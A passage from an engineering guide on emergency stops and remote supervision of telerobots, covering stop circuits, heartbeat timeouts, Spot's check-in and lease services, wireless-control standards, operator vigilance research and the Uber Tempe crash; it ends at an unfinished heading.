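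Portable emergency stop buttons can also cause confusion, because an unplugged button looks the same as a working one. Suppose a technician unplugs a teach pendant and hangs it on the wall. A worker who later sees the robot pushing somebody against a door might grab the pendant and press its red button, but the robot won't stop. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels another metre for every second she loses this way. The 2006 edition warned against confusing active and inactive devices but did not prescribe a remedy.

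Locking unplugged pendants in a cupboard is the cheapest remedy, but it works only if people do it. A button that lights up red when connected and otherwise looks grey is more reliable, as is a cover that closes over the button automatically when the pendant is unplugged. On a site with two robots, someone could also pick up a connected pendant that controls the other robot, so each pendant should carry the same large picture or colour as its robot.

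As of June 2026, ISO had listed no replacement for the third edition of ISO 13850 (ISO, 2015). It had confirmed that edition in December 2020, begun another review in October 2025 and circulated a summary of that review. The standard does not apply to hand-held machines or to machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

### Why the button is a backup

ISO classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids using it as a substitute for guards and other safety functions. Unlike a guard, which works without anyone's attention, an emergency stop works only if a person notices the danger, decides that it is real, and reaches the button.

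Suppose the wall buttons are 10 metres apart and a worker is standing halfway between two of them. She takes one second to notice that the robot is heading for a colleague, another to decide that it isn't going to turn, and three more to walk 5 metres to a button. By then the robot, moving at 1 m/s, has travelled 5 metres. The equipment takes another 0.3 seconds to respond and braking takes 0.2 metres, so the robot stops after 5.5 metres. Its own scanner and brakes could stop it in 0.3 metres.

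Deciding to press the stop button can take longer than a second. People hesitate if pressing it may damage the robot, spoil a morning's work or annoy a manager. They also hesitate because a telerobot that drives itself often does things that look odd but are harmless. A site can shorten the hesitation by never blaming anyone for a press that turns out to be unnecessary.

The button can still stop a robot that keeps pushing after contact, or one whose scanner has missed a person. But the designer should first ask whether the robot would be acceptably safe if nobody pressed anything. If it would not, it needs a lower speed, less force or a barrier, even with a better relay.

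### Keeping the main computer out of the path

The circuit so far is hardwired, meaning the signal passes from the button through the relay to the drives without going through the robot's main computer. It would be cheaper to connect the button to that computer and have its program stop the motors, and in normal operation the two designs would appear to work the same.

The two buttons behave differently when the operator presses them because the computer has failed. Suppose its program freezes just after commanding 1 m/s, and the motor drives go on obeying the last command. The hardwired button still stops the robot, but the software button does not, because the program that should receive its signal is no longer running. With the software button, a milder fault, such as a half-second delay while the computer processes a picture, adds 0.5 metres to the stopping distance at that speed, but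 only when the computer is busy.

Hauke and colleagues point out that the parts of a control system that do not handle safety are usually much larger than those that do. If the stop passes through the program that also plans routes and recognises gauges, a change to either of those functions could affect the stop. The manufacturer would have to assess all of that software to the standard of a safety function, and reassess it after every update.

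Software does have an advantage over a relay, because it can use the robot's current state to fold an arm or make a legged robot sit down. If the button's signal goes to both the main computer and the separate timer of a category 1 stop, the software can make these movements before the timer cuts power, but it can't prevent the stop.

A safety controller also runs software, so a "hardwired" circuit can include a program. The controller checks itself, its program is short, and engineers can restrict who may change it. For a robot with many stop conditions, a safety controller may be safer than a cabinet full of relays that nobody fully understands. A stop button on the operator's touchscreen, however, usually depends entirely on ordinary software, so it should be labeled "pause" and shouldn't look like a red emergency button.

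### The Figure lawsuit

On 21 November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in a dispute that partly concerns an emergency stop. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

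Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* summarises the complaint, which alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash 6 mm deep in the steel door. Gruendel tried to have an emergency stop button added to protect employees near the robots. The company allegedly went along with this at first, then largely abandoned it.

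Other summaries describe the allegation somewhat differently. The law firm DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) says he recommended that Figure maintain a certified emergency stop, and mentions the end of certification efforts. A blog post, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), reports allegations that Figure removed or downgraded an emergency stop certification and that employees stood near robots without reliable stop controls. These are separate claims, because a robot can have a working stop button without a certificate. None of the summaries describes the circuit.

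Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would "thoroughly discredit" his claims in court. According to the complaint, however, Figure told him on 2 September 2025 that the reason was a change in business direction. Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls* reports that he wants a jury trial. As of December 2026, no trial had tested any of the claims, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026).

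Even if the account of the refrigerator is accurate, a button probably would not have stopped the punch, which would have been over before anyone could react, but it could have prevented a second one. The complaint also says that Gruendel urged the chief engineer to move people away from the robots immediately, and distance would have protected the employee from the first punch too.

### The acceptance test

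Before anyone works near the inspection robot, somebody has to show that its stop works with every part healthy and with each part broken in turn. The tester should preferably not be the person who designed the circuit. (ISO 13849-2, which covers this kind of validation, dates from 2012, and DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a draft revision from February 2026.)

The first part needs only a clear, level floor and a tape measure:

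1. List every red button on the site, including those on unplugged pendants, and write down which machines each should stop.
2. Drive the robot at its highest permitted speed and press the first button. Check that every machine on its list stops, and measure how far the robot travels.
3. Keep pushing the drive stick while a colleague releases the button and presses reset. The robot should stay still until the operator centres the stick and gives a new command.
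4. Repeat this for every other button. Then press two together and release only one. The robot should refuse to start.

For the second part, an electrician puts the robot on a stand with its tracks off the floor and introduces one fault at a time:

| Fault to introduce | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Bridge one contact of a button, then press it | The tracks stop, and the relay blocks the restart |
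| Bridge the other contact instead | The same |
| Disconnect one wire | The tracks stop at once |
| Connect the two channels to each other | The relay detects the fault, or the tester records that it cannot |
| Hold one output of the relay closed, then press a button | The tracks stop, and the relay refuses to restart |
| Freeze the main computer while the tracks are turning, then press a button | The tracks stop |
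| Disconnect the supply to the brakes | The brakes close |

Three buttons with two contacts each need six tests for the first two rows alone. After each test, the electrician should remove the fault and reset the relay with the same button, because pressing a different one could hide the fault. A final test on the stairs, with a strap holding the robot, shows whether the brakes close before the robot loses torque.

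The record of each test should give the date, the button, the fault, the expected and actual results, the tester's name and the software version. People need the version to know which tests to repeat after an update. If the actual result differs from the expected one, the robot stays out of service until somebody has repaired the circuit and repeated the test.

The button tests in the first part should then be repeated on a schedule, because the relay can compare the contacts only when they move. At the failure rate assumed earlier, testing once a year instead of every 1,000 hours would raise the chance that the button is dead just before a test from about 51 in a million to about 500 in a million.

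The electrician should number the bridging wires before starting and count them at the end. A forgotten bridge leaves one channel of a button permanently closed, so the last step is to press every button once more.

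## Stopping a robot over a radio or network link

Wires connect the red buttons on the inspection robot's body to its brakes, and the robot stops if one of those wires breaks. The button on the operator's desk in the next room has no wire to the robot, so when she presses it, a computer has to turn the press into a message and send it over a network and a radio link.

A stop command sent over a radio or network link may never reach the robot. The robot may be behind a steel door, a welding machine may be interfering with the signal, or the program on the operator's computer may have frozen. According to *Estop*, Boston Dynamics' reference for the software that sends stop commands to Spot, a stop call raises an error if it fails. That error appears on the operator's computer and has no effect on the robot. Pressing stop again helps only if the link has recovered.

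The robot therefore has to stop by itself when messages stop arriving, just as it does when the wired circuit is broken. The operator's computer sends a heartbeat, a short message repeated several times a second, and a timer on the robot measures the time since the last one arrived. If that time exceeds the timeout, the robot stops as though somebody had pressed the stop button.

An ordinary network connection is a poor substitute for a heartbeat signal, because a computer can't always tell a broken connection from an idle one. By default, Mecademic's robot arms monitor the connection while moving and stop if they detect that it has been lost. But detection can take from a few milliseconds to several seconds, depending on network activity. At 1 m/s, the inspection robot would travel 3 metres in three seconds. Mecademic also offers an explicit timeout, which detects when the controlling program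 has frozen with its connection still open.

### Four events that must stop the robot

EU machinery law requires such a timer on remote-controlled mobile machinery. Section 3.3.3 of Annex III to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) lists four events after which the machine must stop automatically and immediately. The regulation uses "driver" for the person steering, even if that person is in another room.

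| Event | How the inspection robot could detect it |
|---|---|
| The driver loses control | The enabling switch in the drive stick opens |
| The machine receives a stop signal | The desk button's message arrives |
| The control system detects a fault in a safety-related part | The safety relay finds that two contacts disagree |
| No validation signal arrives within a specified time | The heartbeat timer runs out |

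A heartbeat covers only the last of these. If the operator faints, her computer and the link may keep working, so the robot needs another way to detect that she has lost control. Section 3.3.3 gives no figure for the "specified time", which leaves the manufacturer to choose and justify one.

The regulation also requires that a lost, restored or fluctuating network connection not create a hazard, so the machine must not start unexpectedly when the link returns or drop what it is holding when the link fails. If the inspection robot stops receiving a signal, it should therefore make the same posture-dependent stop as when someone presses the red button, including on the stairs.

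### How Spot's check-in works

Boston Dynamics built a heartbeat into Spot's emergency stop service. Up to version 3.2 of the software, the robot's motors would not power on until somebody had set the service up. The exchange has five steps:

1. **Configuration.** A program gives the robot a list of "endpoints", the programs that must keep checking in and can stop it. Each endpoint has a role and a timeout.
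2. **Registration.** Each program registers as one of the endpoints on the list.
3. **First check-in.** The program sends its first message. It has no challenge to answer yet, so the robot returns an error, which the program can ignore, and a challenge, which is a 64-bit number.
4. **Answering the challenge.** The next check-in must contain the number's bitwise complement, which has a 1 wherever the challenge has a 0 and a 0 wherever it has a 1. A challenge that begins 10110010 needs an answer that begins 01001101. The robot then sends a new challenge.
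5. **Timeout.** A correct answer resets that endpoint's timer, but a wrong one does not. If the timer runs out, the robot stops.

Each check-in also carries one of Spot's stop levels, so the same message can permit or withdraw motor power. If endpoints send different levels, the robot applies the most restrictive, according to Boston Dynamics' protocol file (2022). A stop attendant's tablet could therefore stop the robot while the operator's computer was still sending permission to move.

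When the timeout expires, Spot tries to reach a safe state, which may involve sitting down. Its motors lose power at a later deadline, typically 3 to 4 seconds afterwards by default, whatever the robot is doing. With a 2-second timeout, the motors could therefore still have power 5 or 6 seconds after the last valid check-in. The protocol also has an error for attempts to change the configuration while the motors are on, which should prevent a technician from making a standing robot drop by reconfiguring it.

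### A live program and an attentive person

The challenge makes Spot's check-in stronger than a plain repeated message. If a faulty network device kept resending an old heartbeat after the operator's computer had crashed, a simple timer would accept it, but Spot would reject it because the old answer doesn't match the new challenge. A correct answer shows that a program somewhere has recently received a number, processed it and replied, so the link must have worked in both directions.

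A check-in does not show that anybody is watching. Boston Dynamics' client program *estop.py* (2023) uses a background thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the rest) to check in automatically each time a third of the timeout passes. Before each check-in, the thread tests whether to continue, but the default test always returns "true", so the check-ins would carry on even if the operator left.

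The check-ins don't show that the whole program is working. If the part that draws the screen and reads the stop button freezes, the background thread may keep sending check-ins to the robot even though the stop button no longer works. A stop can also be late when nothing has frozen, because in this code it waits for any check-in already in progress. By default, the program may wait as long as the timeout before giving up on a check-in.

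A designer can improve on the default test by checking that the operator is holding an enabling switch and that the screen has responded within the last fraction of a second. Releasing the switch should also send a stop message immediately, without waiting for the timeout. The robot would then stop if the screen froze or the operator left, but not if the operator held the switch without watching.

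### Eighteen hours of silence

Spot's service permits a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds (about 18 hours) for the endpoint whose communications the firmware verifies. At that setting, the client program would by default check in only about once every six hours. The limit is just below 65,535, the largest number that fits in 16 bits, so it probably reflects how the firmware stores the value rather than a judgement about safety. Mecademic's timeout can range from a millisecond to 49 days, and setting it to zero cancels it.

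A robot can therefore have a timeout and still not respond to a lost link for hours. An assessor learns more by asking what the timeout is currently set to and who can change it than by asking whether the robot has one.

In version 3.3, Boston Dynamics made the service optional, and a configuration may now have no endpoints. A reasonable argument for the change is that a robot inspecting a tunnel by itself will pass through places without radio coverage, so if a heartbeat were compulsory, its owner might set an 18-hour timeout. That would look safer on a checklist but give almost no more protection than having no timeout. The disadvantage is that the robot will now run even if somebody forgets to set up a heartbeat, whereas before version 3.3 its motors would have stayed off.

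The change can also cause problems in older programs. After Spot loses contact with an endpoint, an attempt to power it on now returns a "keepalive" error instead of an emergency stop error, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes*. A program that checks only for the old error may give the operator the wrong explanation or none.

### Responding to silence in stages

Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* describes the newer way to handle lost contact, which uses policies. A policy is a list of actions, each taken after a set time without a check-in. In the company's example, the robot records an event after 10 seconds, begins to return by itself after 15, shuts off motor power after 25 and turns itself off after 60. Programs can add or remove policies at any time, and the robot can operate without one. Registering an emergency stop endpoint automatically creates a policy with the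 same timeout as the endpoint, but users can remove that policy too.

Staging is useful because a short silence usually means a weak signal, while a long one may mean that nobody can reach the robot. But a robot following its route at 1 m/s would travel 15 metres before turning back under the example policy. That may be acceptable if its own sensors protect the people it passes, but it is much too far if a person is steering and those sensors are not enough.

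For the inspection robot, the stages could depend on who is choosing the movements:

| Silence | While the operator steers | While the robot follows its own route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | It begins to slow down | It continues |
| 0.5 seconds | The stop becomes final, and the robot discards old commands | It slows to 0.25 m/s |
| 10 seconds | It sounds a buzzer | It stops, after leaving the stairs if it is on them |
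| 60 seconds | It cuts motor power if it has not already done so | It cuts motor power |

In the right-hand column, people depend on the robot's scanner for protection. In the EU, if such a robot needs a remote supervisory function, it must not operate while that function is inactive, so the manufacturer would have to justify any delay before the robot stops.

### How far the robot travels

The distance to a stop depends on every delay between the hazard and the brakes:

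*d* = *v* × (video delay + reaction + command delay + controller delay) + *v*² / 2*a*

where *v* is the speed and *a* is the deceleration. Suppose the picture takes 0.25 seconds to reach the operator, she takes 1.0 second to react, her command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the robot, and the robot's controller takes 0.05 seconds to act. The corridor floor is now wet and oily, so the tracks slip if the robot brakes harder than 1 m/s². At 1 m/s, it travels

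1 × (0.25 + 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.05) + 1² / (2 × 1) = 1.4 + 0.5 = 1.9 metres

The earlier estimate of 1.5 metres assumed a floor with good grip and slightly less delay in the equipment.

If the link fails and the timeout is 0.5 seconds, the robot travels at most

1 × (0.5 + 0.05) + 0.5 = 1.05 metres

after the last heartbeat. This is shorter because nobody has to see anything or react. But it is only the distance from the loss of the link, and a person may already have been in danger by then.

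The worst case combines the two. A worker steps out, the operator sees him and presses the button, and the link fails just before her message would have arrived. The robot then continues for the full 0.5-second timeout, the longest delay a lost stop command can add, which brings the total delay to 1.9 seconds and the distance to 2.4 metres.

### From clear distance to speed limit

The designer can turn the calculation round to find a speed limit. Let *D* be the clear distance, from the robot to the nearest place where somebody could appear, and *T* the total delay. The robot must be able to stop within *D*, so at the limit

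*vT* + *v*² / 2*a* = *D*

Solving this for the speed gives

*v* = √(*a*²*T*² + 2*aD*) − *aT*

On the wet floor, with the results rounded down and the robot's top speed at 1 m/s, the limits are:

| Clear distance | If the stop command arrives (*T* = 1.4 s) | If the link fails at the worst moment (*T* = 1.9 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres | 0.32 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| 1 metre | 0.58 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
| 2 metres | 1 m/s | 0.85 m/s |
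| 3 metres | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |

The right-hand column is the safer basis for a limit if the site relies on the operator's stop, but its figures are for a worker who stands still. Somebody walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s would cover about 4 metres in the 2.9 seconds the robot needs to stop from 1 m/s in the worst case. The designer should either add that distance to the clearance or rely on the robot's own scanner, which doesn't need the link.

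The formula also assumes that the video delay stays at 0.25 seconds. If the picture freezes while the heartbeats continue, the operator sees an empty corridor for as long as the fault lasts, and the delay has no upper limit. To guard against this, the robot could number its video frames, and the operator's computer could return the number of the frame on the screen with each heartbeat. The robot would then stop if the number was too old. The number should come from the displayed frame because a program can receive new frames without displaying them.

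### Choosing the timeout

A shorter timeout reduces the distance the robot travels without a link but causes more needless stops. Suppose the operator's computer sends ten heartbeats a second, or 288,000 over an eight-hour shift, and the link loses 1% of them at random. A timeout of 0.25 seconds expires when two in a row go missing, which would happen about 28 times a shift. With a timeout of 0.5 seconds, at least four in a row have to go missing, which would happen about once in 350 shifts.

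Real losses come in bursts, so the calculation is too optimistic. If a steel door blocks the signal for 0.7 seconds whenever the robot passes it, the robot will stop there every time, even if the link is perfect elsewhere. The designer could move the aerial, add another one, or lengthen the timeout to 1 second. The longer timeout adds 0.5 metres of travel at 1 m/s. But if the robot also slows to 0.5 m/s near the door, it travels only 0.65 metres after the last heartbeat, less than the original 1.05 metres.

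Needless stops can also be unsafe. An operator who has to restart the robot 28 times a day may stop checking the corridor before each restart, and a technician may raise the timeout to a minute without telling anyone. The robot may also stop across a fire exit. Slowing down early, as in the table of stages, reduces the problem. If the robot starts braking after 0.25 seconds without a heartbeat and one arrives before 0.5 seconds, it loses only about 0.2 m/s and can speed up again. If none arrives, it stops within 0.8 metres of where it received the last heartbeat, instead of 1.05 metres.

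### What the wireless standard requires

IEC 62745, a 2017 standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers wireless operator controls for machinery. It distinguishes an active stop, which the operator's unit transmits, from a passive stop, which the machine makes when it receives no valid signal. It lists loss of range, battery failure and electromagnetic interference as possible causes of a passive stop.

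A signal is valid only if it passes the receiver's error checks and carries the right address, so a heartbeat from another machine's controls doesn't count. The standard also provides for "neutral frames", messages that keep the link alive without commanding any hazardous movement. When a link returns, the machine must not act on hazardous commands until it has received a neutral frame. The inspection robot's operator would therefore have to centre the drive stick before driving again, as after an emergency stop.

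Noise on the link can turn one message into another. The standard assumes that one bit in 1,000 arrives wrong, unless the manufacturer can prove a better figure. It lets the manufacturer either show that the receiver would accept a corrupted message less than once in 100 million, or make every pair of valid messages differ in at least four bits, and in more if the messages are long.

Safety functions need a much lower error rate because their messages are frequent. At ten messages a second, the receiver handles 36,000 an hour, and an error rate of one in 100 million would let a corrupted message through about every 2,800 hours. The standard limits undetected errors to 1% of the dangerous failure rate specified for the function. If the specified failure rate is one in a million per hour, on the border between performance levels c and d, the receiver may accept only about three corrupted messages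 in every 10 trillion messages.

The operator also needs a quick way to stop the handset from transmitting, such as a switch that cuts its transmission power or a battery that comes out without tools. The loss of signal then stops the machine even if the stop button is broken.

A draft second edition, on which voting closed in February 2026, would tighten several of these rules. It would require every safety-related wireless control to provide an automatic stop and to reach at least performance level c with category 3, or an equivalent under another standard. It also states that a wireless emergency stop must not be a machine's only one, because a handset may be out of range or have a flat battery. The inspection robot would still need the buttons on its body.

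### One station in command

If two people can send movement commands at once, each may see the robot do something they did not ask for. The European Union requires that using one control position prevent the use of the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. Each remote control unit must also clearly identify the machine it controls, which matters when one operator controls robots in two different corridors.

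Spot gives command to one program at a time through a "lease". A program has to keep sending messages to retain its lease. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* explains that if the messages stop for long enough, the robot marks the lease as "stale" and other programs can acquire it. This prevents a crashed computer from keeping exclusive command of the robot.

Another program can also seize a lease that is still in use. The software company DroneDeploy warns that its "acquire" function takes the lease by force if another program holds it, and a tutorial by UW Robot Learning (2021) compares a similar command to the "hijack" option on Spot's own controls. A forced takeover may be necessary if the current operator has collapsed, but at other times it could interrupt someone moving the robot's arm away from a colleague.

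An exclusive lease ensures that only one program commands the robot, but not that the right person is using that program. During a planned handover, the inspection robot should stand still while the new operator confirms that she can see the corridor and has centred her control stick. The old operator's screen should then show clearly that she no longer has command. A forced takeover should stop the robot before transferring command. In both cases, everyone who could stop the robot before the change should still be able to stop it.

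### Securing the stop channel

An attacker can use the link to make the robot stop or to keep it moving. Jamming blocks the heartbeats, so the robot stops when the timeout expires. This may strand the robot somewhere awkward, but stopping is safer than continuing to move. Replaying recorded messages is more dangerous. If an attacker blocks the operator's signal and replays an hour of her heartbeats, a robot with a simple timer would keep moving even if she pressed the stop button.

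Because the challenge changes, replaying an old answer doesn't work. But anyone who knows that the answer is the challenge's bitwise complement can compute it, so a correct answer doesn't show who sent it. Spot has a separate login to identify the sender, which the UW Robot Learning tutorial puts before the emergency stop setup. A stronger heartbeat would include a code that depends on both the challenge and a secret key, so that only the intended station could produce the right answer.

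EU law now requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the risks, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Remote-controlled machinery must respond only to the intended control units. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, which would help an assessor find out who had lengthened a timeout. The draft of the wireless standard adds a clause on cybersecurity and sets out levels of protection against jamming and replay.

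Security measures can prevent a stop. If the operator's password expires during a run, the robot may reject all her commands, including the stop command. The simplest protection is to make the heartbeat depend on the same login, so that the robot also rejects her heartbeats and stops when the timeout expires. The stop buttons on the robot's body should never need a password.

### Cutting the link on purpose

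Tests should break the link in different ways, because a clean break is the easiest fault to detect. With the corridor clear, a tester could try the following:

1. **Switch off the operator's radio** while the robot drives at top speed. On the wet floor it should stop within 1.05 metres. Repeat this ten times, because the result depends on how recently the last heartbeat arrived.
2. **Freeze the program on her desk** but leave the network connected. Freeze the screen and the heartbeat thread separately. The robot should stop both times.
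3. **Block one direction at a time.** If only the video fails, the heartbeats may continue, and the robot should still stop.
4. **Add delay and random losses** until the robot starts to stop needlessly. This shows how much margin the normal link has.
5. **Restore the link while holding the stick forward.** The robot should stay still.
6. **Try to take command from a second station.** The robot should refuse or stop first, and both stations should still be able to stop it.
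7. **Replay a recording of old heartbeats** with the real station switched off. The timer should run out as usual.

The tester can measure the distance in the first test from a video that shows both the radio's power light and the robot. The tester should then repeat the test on the stairs, with a strap holding the robot, because the link may fail there too.

Somebody should also drive the whole route slowly and log the longest gap between heartbeats at each point. New shelving or a parked lorry can create a dead spot, so the survey needs repeating when the site changes. The record should include the timeout, read from the robot after a restart, because a software update or a program that sets its own configuration may have changed it since the last test.

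## Keeping a person watching

The link tests show that the inspection robot will stop when the operator presses the button on her desk, or when the link fails. But if she is looking away when a worker steps into the corridor, she won't press it. The stopping distances are based on the assumption that she notices the worker and reacts within one second. That is reasonable for someone watching the screen and expecting trouble, but it is little more than a guess after two quiet hours.

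Attention fades during long, quiet watches. People also come to trust a machine that rarely fails, and someone who hasn't been controlling the robot needs time to work out what is happening. These problems have different remedies, so a designer should consider them separately.

### Attention during a quiet watch

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed faint echoes. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial, one small step each second. About a dozen times every half-hour it jumped twice as far, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second, and did no better for the rest of the two-hour watch. People who rested for half an hour between half-hour watches did not show this decline.

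In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) cites Mackworth's work and concludes that even highly motivated people can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She therefore calls "monitoring for unlikely abnormalities" humanly impossible and would give the job to an automatic audible alarm. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

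Mackworth's 26% figure doesn't apply directly to a plant corridor. His signals were faint and brief, and a robot driving towards a man in orange overalls is much easier to see. But his subjects had about 24 signals an hour to keep them alert, while the robot's operator may wait months for a real hazard.

### Trust in a machine that rarely fails

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people catch automation's mistakes. Their subjects used a flight simulator, tracking a target and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. The subjects were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about 33% of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

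People whose only task was to watch the engine caught the faults efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This is a good reason to give a stop attendant no other duty.

The simulated system failed far more often than a good robot would. If the inspection robot stops correctly for 999 people out of 1,000, the operator may see hundreds of correct stops before the one time she has to act, and each one gives her another reason to look at something else.

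### Time to take over

In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long people need to take back control of an automated car. They put 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to resume driving when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

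The inspection robot, moving at 1 m/s, would travel 6.6 metres before stopping if its operator took 6.1 seconds to respond, compared with 1.5 metres when she is alert. An emergency would probably make her respond faster, but she could take hold of the controls without understanding the situation. Bainbridge notes that control room operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who has to act at once can rely only on the little she already knows.

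The delay matters less if the operator only has to stop the robot, because she can press the button with very little understanding of the situation. She needs to understand much more to steer a robot off the stairs with its arm raised. A site should therefore ask a surprised operator only to stop the robot, and give her time to study the cameras before she moves it again.

### Bainbridge's ironies

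Bainbridge argues more broadly that automation can make the operator's job harder. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates as much of the work as possible. The operator is left with a possibly arbitrary set of tasks that the designer couldn't automate, and also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

An operator who only watches the automation gradually loses the skill she needs to take over, because she no longer gets practice from doing the work herself. She also needs more skill than before, since she is most likely to take over when something unusual has gone wrong.

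The operator can't check each of the computer's decisions as it happens, because the company installed the computer to make some decisions faster and better than a person can. She can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

Her examples come mainly from process plants, and she accepts that the remedy depends on the process. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't build such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

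### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the person supposed to be watching the road looked at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras.

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving system. The company required its driver to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m., the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at about 45 mph, or 20 metres per second. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road ahead, where there was no crosswalk.

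| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | It continues along its route | She looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Its radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | She is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | She is looking down |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second | She is looking down |
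| 1 | It is still holding back braking | She looks up |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | She is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Her steering disengages the automation | She turns the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because it made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict her path.

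Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid violent braking at false alarms. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car would not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber relied on the driver in these situations, but the car did not warn her when the delay began. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it.

The driver's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond in time to prevent the crash.

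Uber had also removed several protections. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat beside the driver and took notes on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made the notes easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It also switched off Volvo's automatic braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and nobody had designed the brakes to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The car's standard braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

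A camera recorded the driver's face, but managers rarely reviewed the videos, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. Uber had reason to expect a problem, because it had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not Uber.

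The driver broke a clear rule, and she would probably have prevented the death if she had been paying attention. But she had driven the route 73 times with the automation on, and research gave Uber good reason to expect that some drivers would stop watching. The NTSB concluded that humans are "very poor" at watching automation for failures.

When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car and limited the speed to 25 mph. A new camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a manager. Uber also cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours to four, with a break after two hours. The NTSB welcomed these changes but did not measure how well they kept people attentive. The technical changes are easier to assess. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before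 the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian.

### How many robots one person can supervise

Uber had two people for each car and reduced that to one. Companies that run telerobots usually want to go further and give each operator several machines. A common estimate of how many she can handle is the "fan-out", which Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed in 2003:

*F* = *N* / *I* + 1

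where *N* is the neglect time, how long a robot can work acceptably without her, and *I* is the interaction time, how long she then spends helping it. If a robot can work for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, *F* is 9/1 + 1 = 10. While the first robot works alone, she can give one minute to each of nine others, and then she returns to the first.

This only works if the robots need help one at a time. If each of the ten instead needs help a tenth of the time, independently of the rest, then while she is helping one, there is about a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹) that at least one of the other nine needs her too.

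The last column gives the estimated waiting, assuming that the robots wait in a queue and that the nine minutes and the one minute are averages of times that vary randomly (with an exponential distribution).

| Robots | Chance that another also needs help | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 6 seconds |
| 3 | 19% | 13 seconds |
| 5 | 34% | 31 seconds |
| 10 | 61% | 2 minutes |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume she understands each robot's situation as soon as she turns to it. In 2008, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting times to a simulation of one operator controlling several drones. The number she could handle fell by up to 67%, mainly because of the time lost when she had not realised what was happening. A reduction that large would lower a limit of ten robots to about three.

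Several robots may also need help at the same time for the same reason. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo driverless taxis blocked streets and the company temporarily suspended service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. If a plant loses its lighting or its radio network, all ten inspection robots may stop at once, and staffing for an average day won't be enough.

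A safely parked robot can wait two minutes for help with little harm, but even six seconds is too long if the operator is supposed to see a worker and stop the robot in time. Fan-out estimates how many robots she can help, not how many she can keep safe by watching. When safety depends on watching, the safe assumption is one robot per person, and only while that person stays attentive.

### Robotaxis and remote assistance

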